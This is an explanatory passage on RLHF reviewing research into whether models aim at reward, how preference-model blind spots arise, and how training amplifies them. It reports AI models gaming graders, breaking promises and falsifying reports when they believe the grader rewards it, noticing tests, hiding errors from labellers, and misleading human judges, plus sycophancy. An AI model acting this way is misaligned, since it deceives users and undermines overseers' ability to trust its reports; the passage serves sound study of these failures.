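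2. The change strengthens whatever computation produced the answer. If the network gave answer A through a general tendency to agree, a high score strengthens that tendency. It strengthens reasoning about scores only if such reasoning helped to produce the answer.
3. Early in training, an agent has no concept of a score, so training builds up other tendencies first.
4. An agent that later comes to understand its training has a reason not to pursue the score, because doing so would eventually replace the aims it already has.
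5. Selecting for high scores doesn't imply an aim of getting them. It selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies a high score. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main goal.

Turner concluded that trained agents would probably not pursue reward as their main aim, though some might value it to a lesser degree.

The first two steps describe the update rule accurately, and they apply to RLHF with a preference model. The last step is also convincing. If warmth always raises the score, training can't distinguish a model that is simply warm from one that is warm in order to raise its score. Together, the steps show that a model trained on a score isn't necessarily pursuing it, but they can't show that it isn't pursuing it.

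The third step is weak for language models, and Turner has since abandoned it. A language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning, benchmarks and graders before its own reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about them from the start. *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that already reasoned explicitly about reward when its alignment training began. The fourth step is more speculative, since it requires a model with settled aims and enough foresight to protect them.

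Others dispute how widely the argument applies. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some systems explicitly search for high scores. In best-of-N, for example, the software selects the answer that the preference model scores highest, whatever the behaviour model's tendencies.

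### Representing what scores well

To aim at a score, a model must internally represent what will earn it. Researchers look for this representation with probes, which are small models trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023) used probes on models trained with DPO. The probes identified whether the feedback was positive or negative with at least 99.8% accuracy from the activity of only five layers. This shows that the activity contains the information, but a probe could succeed merely because the network represents tone or sentiment, as almost any language model does.

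Stronger evidence comes from altering a model's internal activity and observing the effect on its behaviour. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that fewer than 1% of the numbers in a hidden state were enough to predict whether a model would answer correctly. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they set the most predictive 1% to zero in one layer at a time. Average accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, but fell only to 74.6% when they picked the numbers at random. They call the causal evidence preliminary, partly because the selected numbers may just be unusually large. The reward was also the correctness of an answer, not a preference model's score, and a network could estimate its chance of success without aiming at reward.

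### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested for the aim more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about the grader changes its behaviour. The grader is whatever process scores the model's answers, such as a preference model or a program that runs tests.

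Simply telling a model what the grader rewards is unreliable, because the model may treat the statement as false or as part of a test. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. These presented claims about what the grader rewarded as true, but never showed an AI acting on those claims.

The researchers' first attempts failed because a model that learned that the grader liked a certain coding style might conclude that users liked it too, so adopting the style didn't show whose preference it was following. In the next test, one copy of a model learned that the grader preferred one style and users the opposite, while a second copy learned the reverse. If both copies used the style the grader preferred, the grader's preference was outweighing the users'. The researchers ran the same test with OpenAI's leadership in place of users.

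To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's lean towards the grader.

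They then applied the method to four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's average tendency to side with the grader grew over the run, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

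In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using the tool. The beliefs were either that the grader rewarded honesty and OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, or the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
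| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's 91% honesty rate depended heavily on a belief about grading. Under both beliefs, the early snapshot broke its promise less often after the fine-tuning than before, probably because the documents made honesty more prominent. The difference between the two columns is therefore more informative than either figure alone. In a second test, which pressed the model to falsify regulatory reports, beliefs about the grader again had little effect on the early snapshot's behaviour and a large effect on the late one's.

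Højmark and colleagues report that earlier work by Marks and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), also used invented documents, to instil beliefs about what preference models score highly, and that the models then generalised to behave accordingly. This shows that a model can turn information about a preference model's scoring into matching behaviour. Because the researchers supplied the beliefs, it does not show that ordinary RLHF gives a model that information or a reason to use it.

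The o3 study is less artificial because its snapshots came from a real training run and the tendency grew without anyone training for it. But the planted beliefs were false, the tasks were mostly short, and the evidence for growth comes from a single run. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The definition doesn't specify whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

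The study also provides little direct evidence about preference models, because its documents described an automated code grader. The team separately tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to pass unit tests by any means, including editing the test files. One became far more sensitive to the grader's preferences than the original model: its average gap on a coding-style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The other model's gap rose from 2 to 15 points. Both were rewarded for passing unit tests, so the result may not carry over to chat models trained on preference scores. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such chat models may be most aware of grading in conversation, but the team measured reward-seeking in coding and report-falsification tasks, not in ordinary chat.

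### Reasoning about reward

Some models also write about their graders in their reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI studied the same stretch of o3's training and found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased on both capability and alignment tests. On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model explicitly mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole increase, because in one test the share of samples that mentioned oversight grew while the reasoning stayed about the same length. More recent training runs at OpenAI showed a similar trend.

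Such remarks don't show conclusively what a model is aiming at. In one of OpenAI's tests, reasoning about reward became more common while the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. The absence of such remarks is equally hard to interpret. In a test that invited the model to falsify records, this kind of reasoning appeared in 54.9% of samples late in the capabilities training and 2.7% in the deployed model, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing it down.

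Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, is also ambiguous evidence of reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account of the o3 study, notes that a model may learn a fixed trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about reward at all. In a clearer example, a late snapshot of o3 received a request for a random odd number, along with a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. It reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

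### What each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Current support |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as the preference model favours | Scores for answers written before and after training | Strong for successful reinforcement learning; weaker for DPO |
| Ranks as the preference model does | Probabilities of both answers, allowing for length and wording | Poor in the models tested in 2024; little evidence on newer ones |
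| Represents what scores well | Internal activity that predicts scores and changes behaviour when altered | Partial, with the causal evidence concerning correctness |
| Aims at the score | Behaviour that follows a change in beliefs about scoring alone | Good for o3 snapshots and a code grader; not established for ordinary RLHF |

An experiment could test whether RLHF teaches a behaviour model to aim for a high score from the preference model or only builds a habit of agreeing. Researchers could take copies of the model from before and after RLHF, and plant in some the belief that the preference model favours agreement and in others the belief that it favours correction. They could do the same with beliefs about what users favour. After RLHF, a model with only the habit would keep agreeing with users who say the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, whichever belief it held, while a model aiming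 for the score would start correcting them once it believed that corrections scored better.

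## Where the preference model's blind spots come from

A behaviour model learns from the preference model's scores, whether it has a habit of agreeing or aims for high scores. If the preference model scores a false answer above a true one, either kind of behaviour model will tend to give the false answer. The preference model can score answers this way even when its training goes as planned.

### What counts as a blind spot

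A blind spot is a difference between answers that matters to the people served, but that the preference model's score leaves out or counts in the wrong direction. Let v(x, y) be the value of answer y to those people, as they would judge it with full information and plenty of time. The preference model has a blind spot for a kind of difference if changing an answer only in that way raises v but, on average, leaves the score r(x, y) unchanged or lowers it.

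The user who asks about the Great Wall is better off with B, the polite correction, but A, the warm falsehood, scores 1 and B only 0.5, so the scores rank the two answers in the wrong order. Whether the preference model has a blind spot for truth in particular is harder to tell, because A is also warmer than B. Testing this would require two equally warm answers, one true and one false.

Unlike a blind spot, random label noise averages out. Suppose one labeller in five clicks without reading. If 73% would otherwise have chosen B over C, about 68% now will. The gap between the scores shrinks, though B stays ahead, and the sampling error falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 labels to half a point with 10,000. But if 62% of labellers choose A over B because they don't know how narrow the Wall is, extra labels establish the wrong order more firmly.

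Over-optimisation happens during training, when the behaviour model learns to exploit a blind spot. The blind spot itself is a property of the preference model's scores and exists before anyone trains a behaviour model on them. It may do little harm while the behaviour model rarely writes the answers it affects.

Some blind spots begin with the labellers, who may be unable to check an answer or may favour the wrong things in it. Others arise because of gaps in the comparisons, or because of what the preference model learned before it saw any comparisons. (Averaging over people who disagree, covered earlier, can also produce them.)

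### What labellers cannot check

Anthropic's workers could have clicked on the broken web links in the answers they preferred, but labellers often have no way to check a model's work. When a model acts as an agent, running commands or searching the web, the labeller may see only a log or a summary of what it did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF learns in this situation.

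In one of their cases, an agent has to install CUDA, a software package for NVIDIA's graphics chips. It can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with an extra instruction that hides any error messages. The labeller sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent never tried to install it or the installation failed and the agent hid the error. Suppose the labeller is trusting, and puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10%. With some illustrative values, the outcomes look like this:

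| What happens | True value | What the log shows | Value to the labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | 4 | Success message | 4 |
| Installation fails openly | −1 | Error message | −1 |
| Installation fails and the agent hides it | −3 | Nothing about CUDA | −0.3 |
| Agent skips the installation | 0 | Nothing about CUDA | −0.3 |

A hidden failure is the worst outcome, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. To the labeller it looks 0.7 better than an open failure, so under the Bradley–Terry model the labeller chooses it 67% of the time. Someone who knew what had happened would choose it only 12% of the time. If half of all installations succeed, hiding errors has an average true value of 0.5 but an apparent value of 1.85. Installing openly has a true and apparent value of 1.5, so a behaviour model that maximises the learned score will hide its errors.

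With these values, hiding errors stops being advantageous once the labeller puts the chance of a hidden failure above one in three. Lang and colleagues calculated the corresponding threshold for their own values, and the simulated agent switched behaviour exactly where they predicted.

A labeller who is too suspicious causes a different fault. In a second case, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which produces pages of output that the user doesn't want. If the labeller assumes that a missing entry means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to turn on detailed logging. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hidden errors deceptive inflation. Their definitions compare averages and don't require any intention to deceive.

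Lang and colleagues proved that if the behaviour that maximises the learned score isn't truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the labeller sees, that the preference model learns from unlimited comparisons, and that the truly best behaviour doesn't maximise the learned score. It also assumes that labellers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model given what they believe, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic. The result applies to DPO too, because DPO fits the same labels.

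Accounting for what labellers can see doesn't always solve the problem. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent gave the instruction to hide errors, so the labels can determine only an average of the two outcomes' values. Scores that are much higher for success with hidden errors than for ordinary success fit the labels equally well. In four simulated cases, the standard method never found the best behaviour. A version that used the labeller's exact beliefs, which developers wouldn't normally know, found it in three cases and failed in one where this ambiguity remained.

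*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each question, and ten students of computing or electronics judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

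| Task and training signal | Change in share approved | Wrong answers judged correct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, preference model from general chat comparisons | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. To keep the comparison fair, the last two columns include only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After RLHF, the models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the faulty program from before training, which was easy to spot, had passed 58.3%.

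The programming result doesn't involve a learned preference model because there weren't enough human judgements to train one. Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because they had seen that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

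Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection to the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attributing much of the effect to major bugs in the code. The preference model never saw the passage, so it had no way to reward correct answers. The behaviour model saw only the beginning, which was enough to answer the question about one time in eight. When the critics gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, its accuracy rose to about 70% during training. They reran only the version with general chat comparisons and didn't repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied that they withheld the passage from the preference model on purpose, to represent labellers with no time to read long documents.

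Both sides agree that the preference model lacked the facts it needed. The study therefore illustrates what happens when a preference model can't check an answer, but its percentages are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

### What labellers favour

Labellers may also have the facts available and still choose an answer for reasons that don't serve the user. The best-known example is sycophancy, where a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origin in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model whose score was a weighted sum of these features.

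All else being equal, an answer that matched the user's views was more likely to win the comparison. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest, and no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. A preference model trained on these comparisons could therefore learn to reward both truth and agreement, which conflict when the user is wrong.

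Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote several replies to each. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare corrections gave no explanation, so some of that margin may reflect detail rather than agreement. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who judged the same kind of pair without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers didn't hold the misconceptions, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They were probably persuaded, so this is partly another case of labellers who couldn't check the claims. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because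 the researchers had picked each from 4,096 attempts.

More recent work suggests that labellers' preference for agreement is weaker and less consistent than the usual account implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. They used a language model to rate how much each answer agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. Its verdicts matched people's about 92% of the time in tests. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

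| User's claim | Anthropic's comparisons | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Anthropic's crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the prompts. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users on answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries to study diverse values. In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement was for agreement with valid claims. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel. The difference may come from who gives the labels and what they are asked to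 judge, although the prompts also differ.

Qualities other than agreement can also mislead a preference model. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each quality, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each, exaggerating that quality and changing as little else as possible. They then rewrote the result to remove the quality and compared the two rewritten versions, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. This comes close to the single-feature test in the definition of a blind spot. Three people judged each pair, and their majority verdict was the standard for evaluating four public preference models, all trained on the same collection of comparisons.

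The preference models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. On average across the five qualities, having more of a quality correlated at +0.36 with being preferred by a preference model, but at −0.12 with being preferred by people.

Some of this error comes from the labels and some from how the models learn from them. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers used jargon, labellers chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The trained models preferred jargon much more strongly. Labellers favoured lists more, at 65.5%, but the preference models' choices about lists were close to those of the people in the experiment. Favouring lists may not be an error if they are easier to read.

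The preference models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but disagreed with the majority on roughly 40% of these pairs. They had learned approximately how often people prefer flattery, but not in which cases. Language models acting as judges had a much stronger bias, picking the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This matters because more and more labels now come from AI. The questions were in English and had no follow-up. The samples were also small, and a majority of three is a noisy standard, so some of the disagreement is probably chance.

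Labellers' choices might also depend on their state of mind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress during labelling changes what people reward, perhaps making them favour quick and intense emotional validation. Moods would average out if they varied independently around a stable norm, but a lasting shift in one direction would not.

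Checks on agreement between labellers wouldn't detect such a shift. Suppose rested labellers are evenly divided between A and B, while 70% of stressed labellers choose A, the warmer answer. If stressed labellers provide 60% of the labels, A wins 62% of the time overall. Two rested labellers agree half the time, but two stressed ones agree 58% of the time, so a developer who used agreement as a sign of quality would favour the stressed labellers.

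Nobody has tested the hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no results. Most public evidence of psychological strain among such workers is about people who review harmful content, not people who compare chatbot answers. A direct test would need data such as workloads, breaks and what each labeller had seen earlier in the day, which the companies that collect the labels usually don't release.

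### What the comparisons never vary

A blind spot can arise even if labellers know all the facts and choose well. If two features always occur together in the comparisons, the labels don't show which one people wanted.

The Great Wall answers have this problem, since the only warm answer is also the only false one. Suppose the score is a sum of separate contributions. Let w be the amount that warmth adds over mere politeness, and t the amount that truth adds. A has the warmth and B has the truth, so the gap of 0.5 between them requires only that w − t = 0.5. Many combinations fit, but they imply very different scores for D, an answer that corrects the user as warmly as A agrees with them:

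| Warmth adds (w) | Truth adds (t) | Score for D | What the score does with truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 3 | Rewards it |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Ignores it |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Penalises it |

All three rows predict the same choices between A, B and C, so even a million more labels on those answers couldn't distinguish between the rows. An earlier variation of the example assumed the first row by giving D a score of 3. A few comparisons of A with D would show which row is right, but labellers see D only if a model writes it.

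Features of real answers seldom coincide perfectly, but when two are strongly correlated, few comparisons show which one labellers prefer. If the longer answer is also the more complete one in 98% of 10,000 comparisons, only the other 200 help to show whether labellers wanted length or completeness. If those 200 labels are unreliable, the preference model can learn to reward the wrong feature.

Preference models can mistake something that accompanies the cause of a choice for the cause itself, an error researchers call causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates the general problem using the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained to get the coin may learn to run to the right instead, and nothing in its training reveals the difference. *Factored Causal Representation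 Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same error in preference models for mathematics, where changing only the length of a solution may change its score even though the solution is no better or worse.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features accompanying the real cause, noisy labels and incomplete information about the situation all made this confusion worse. The effect of noise complicates the distinction drawn above. Noise averages out over many labels, but when labels are limited it can obscure the few comparisons that would have separated two features, and so help create a blind spot. In the study, behaviour models trained on the mistaken scores typically ended up in situations unlike those in the comparisons, with a high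 predicted score and a low true one.

Causal confusion may also account for some sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that when users' claims are mostly valid, comparisons could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the preference model to favour agreement in general. If most users in the data are right, "agree with the user" and "say what is true" usually favour the same answer. The first rule may be easier to learn because a preference model can apply it without knowing whether the user is right.

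### What the base model brings

When the comparisons don't settle a question, a preference model's score can depend on what the model learned in pretraining. It starts as a language model, so an enormous amount of text has already shaped its hidden states before it is trained on any comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that traces of pretraining remain after training on preferences.

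They used exhaustive token search, a method from their own 2025 paper. It takes a question that calls for a one-word reply, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and has the preference model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, whereas ordinary testing covers only the answers that someone thought to try or that a model happened to write.

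The 2025 paper applied the search to ten leading preference models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma models. The choice of base model explained over a quarter of the variance in how differently they ranked the tokens. One developer had trained two of the preference models on the same comparisons, but the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest and the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

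The 2026 paper measured the pattern with 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had already classified. Llama-based preference models ranked words of agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words of communion, such as "friends" and "relationships", lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The difference is relative and of medium size. Even the Llama-based models averaged more words of communion (3.7) than of agency (2.3) among their ten highest-scoring tokens, while the Gemma-based ones had five and none.

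Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words, both before and after the companies tuned them to follow instructions. They also calculated an implicit reward, the score that would turn one language model into the other. For each token, they took the logarithm of its probability under Llama divided by its probability under Gemma, and weighted the result by the average of the two probabilities so that tokens neither model would write didn't dominate the list. "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second from last, above only a piece of formatting. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

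These comparisons can't rule out every other difference between the finished preference models, so the team trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same labelled comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 labelled comparisons from one collection, the gap was widest at the start, shrank over roughly the first third of training and then stayed constant.

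They next varied the amount of data, training on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second collection. The source of the comparisons made little difference, but the quantity mattered. It took roughly 100,000 to largely remove the gap between Llama and Gemma, which is a lot for many developers. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference, described earlier, has about 7,000 pairs.

Training on 100,000 comparisons doesn't always remove the differences between preference models built on different base models. Those built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and after that much training they still differed from those built on the other two families. Two preference models from another team still differed widely after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text,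 which may also preserve its leanings.

These leanings show that the labels leave part of the score undetermined and that the base model determines the rest. They aren't blind spots in themselves, because neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer. But the preference model could inherit a leaning that does matter in the same way, such as one towards a common misconception in the pretraining text, if few comparisons involve it.

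One-word answers are also a narrow test, because people seldom ask a chatbot for a single word, and the same leaning might have little effect on the score of a longer answer. Models also divide words into tokens differently, so the researchers could compare only the tokens that both vocabularies contain. The 2025 paper did find similar patterns in answers of two and nine tokens, using a search that finds high-scoring text but not necessarily the highest-scoring. But no one has yet shown how much these leanings affect the scores of ordinary paragraphs, or that they noticeably change a behaviour model's advice.

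### Why held-out accuracy misses these errors

Developers detect overfitting by measuring how accurately the preference model ranks answers in comparisons held out from training. This test can miss blind spots, because the same kind of labeller judged the same kind of answer under the same conditions in both the training and held-out sets.

Suppose 62% of labellers wrongly choose A over B. A preference model that ranks A first agrees with 62% of the held-out labels for that pair, while one that ranks B first agrees with only 38%. A developer who corrected the error would therefore see accuracy on this pair drop by 24 percentage points. Testing on new labellers may not reveal the error either. InstructGPT's preference models did almost as well on new labellers as on the original ones, but the new labellers worked from the same instructions and had the same limited means of checking facts.

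A held-out test is no better at exposing causal confusion. If warm answers are false and polite ones true throughout the training comparisons, the same will be true of a random held-out sample. A preference model that rewards only warmth would then get the same results as one that rewards both truth and warmth, but rewards warmth more.

Some benchmarks avoid this problem by using independently chosen pairs with more reliable labels, but a single average can still hide a blind spot. If 2% of the test pairs depend on spotting a dangerous dose in a medical answer, a preference model that gets all of them wrong loses only two percentage points of accuracy. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their preference models to stop favouring particular qualities, the models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, while average RewardBench scores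 hardly changed. The differences that Christian and colleagues found were also among models that performed similarly on RewardBench.

High accuracy also doesn't show that a preference model has learned what makes an answer good. Sharma and colleagues' weighted sum of 23 features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices in Anthropic's data. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. The two could make different mistakes and still have nearly the same accuracy, so accuracy alone wouldn't show which of them rewarded agreement with a false belief.

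Asking people to judge the finished behaviour model has the same weakness when they can't check its answers. In the study by Wen and colleagues, approval rose after training while correctness stayed about the same. A developer who saw only the approval ratings would have concluded that the model had improved.

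## How blind spots become reinforced behaviour

Whether training turns a blind spot into a reinforced behaviour depends on the preference model's scores and on the answers the reference model already writes. Shapira and colleagues showed that training raises the rate of a behaviour exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with the exponentiated score, exp(r/β), among the reference model's own answers. Training lowers the rate when the correlation is negative.

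### The covariance formula

Let g(x, y) be any measure of behaviour, for example 1 if answer y agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal behaviour model π* multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. From this it follows that

(average of g under π*) − (average of g under π_ref) = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z(x)

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here, all averages are over the reference model's answers, and Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β).

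For the Great Wall answers at β = 0.5, exp(r/β) is 7.39 for A, 2.72 for B and 0.37 for C, with an average of 3.41. Only A agrees with the user, so the average of agreement times exp(r/β) is 0.3 × 7.39, or 2.22. The product of their separate averages is 0.3 × 3.41, or 1.02. The covariance is therefore 1.19. Dividing it by 3.41 gives 0.35, so agreement rises by 35 percentage points, from 30% to the 65% found earlier.

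Biologists use the same formula for natural selection. *The Price equation program* (2018) describes how selection changes the average of a trait by an amount equal to the trait's covariance with relative fitness, if individuals pass the trait on unchanged. In RLHF, the answers are the population, and exp(r/β)/Z(x) corresponds to relative fitness.

If an answer either shows a behaviour or doesn't, training multiplies the odds of that behaviour by the average of exp(r/β) among answers that show it, divided by the average among answers that don't. These averages are 7.39 for agreeing and 1.71 for correcting, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by 4.3.

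### Light training

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the change in behaviour is close to Cov(g, r)/β, which uses the covariance with the score itself rather than with its exponential. In the example, Cov(g, r) is 0.3 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.35, or 0.195. This equals the change calculated for A in a single training step, because both calculations multiply A's probability by its advantage.

The approximation is accurate when β is large but gets worse as β shrinks. At β = 10 it predicts a rise of 1.95 percentage points, and the true rise is 1.96. At β = 1 it predicts 19.5 points against a true 19.2, and at β = 0.5 it predicts 39 against 35. At β = 0.1 it predicts an impossible 195 points.

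Whether light training makes agreement more or less common depends only on the mean gap, which is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. The agreeing answer, A, scores 1, while the correcting answers, B and C, average 0.07 when weighted by how often the reference model gives them. The mean gap is therefore 0.93, so light training makes agreement more common.

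Multiplying the mean gap by p(1 − p), where p is the reference model's rate of agreement, gives the covariance: 0.93 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195. When the reference model almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, hardly becomes more sycophantic. This protection is weaker under stronger training, which corresponds to a smaller β. If the reference model agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time, and B and C kept their proportions, the optimum would agree 4% of the time at β = 0.5 but 72% of the time at β = 0.1.

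### Best-of-N

Best-of-N has its own version of the formula. Let U(y) be the chance that another answer from the reference model scores no higher than y. The rate of a behaviour then changes by

N · Cov( g, U^(N−1) )

The formula uses only each answer's rank, U. With many draws, U is raised to a high power, so only answers near the top keep appreciable weight. A behaviour then becomes more common if it appears more often among the highest-scoring answers than among answers overall.

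The proof assumes that no two draws tie, so to apply it to the example, we treat A, B and C as each standing for many wordings with slightly different scores. The agreeing wordings fill the top 30% of the ranking. With N = 4, their covariance with U³ is 0.115. Agreement rises by four times that, or 0.46, from 30% to 76%, which matches the direct calculation. Unlike the first formula, this one doesn't assume ideal training.

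### What training leaves alone

If a feature has no correlation with exp(r/β), training doesn't change how often it appears. A preference model whose scores don't depend on truth therefore leaves the behaviour model's existing errors in place, but doesn't train it to say false things.

A feature that the preference model ignores may still accompany one that it rewards, so training can reinforce both. Suppose that a preference model rewards warmth and ignores truth, and that the reference model gives warm answers half the time. If 40% of both its warm and its cool answers are false, the overall error rate stays at 40% however warm the model becomes. If instead 60% of the warm answers and 20% of the cool ones are false, the error rate still starts at 40%, but training that makes 90% of answers warm raises it to 56%, even though no label favoured an answer for being false.

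One such correlation may be hard to avoid, because a model that uses more of a limited answer for features that raise its score has less room for everything else. Length, formatting and reassurance could then displace caveats even though the preference model does not penalise caveats.

A behaviour that the reference model never shows has zero covariance with everything, so reweighting can't produce it. Experiments on reasoning are mostly consistent with this. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two percentage points, but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three points. Training had mainly made the model more reliable at what it could already do. Controlled experiments in *Select and Improve* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning amplified reasoning patterns from earlier training. The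 model learned to use the pattern that suited each type of problem, so a pattern became more common overall when the training set contained more problems of its type. A higher overall rate needn't mean that the model is now more likely to show the behaviour on any given prompt.

Developers cannot check that a model never produces a given behaviour. If a behaviour appears in one answer in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will probably miss it, but a training run with a million answers will include it about a hundred times. *PoEM* (2026) proposes a way to preview a reward's effects before training on it, but says nobody has tested whether the method predicts rare failures that are missing from its samples.

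### When rare scores reverse the direction

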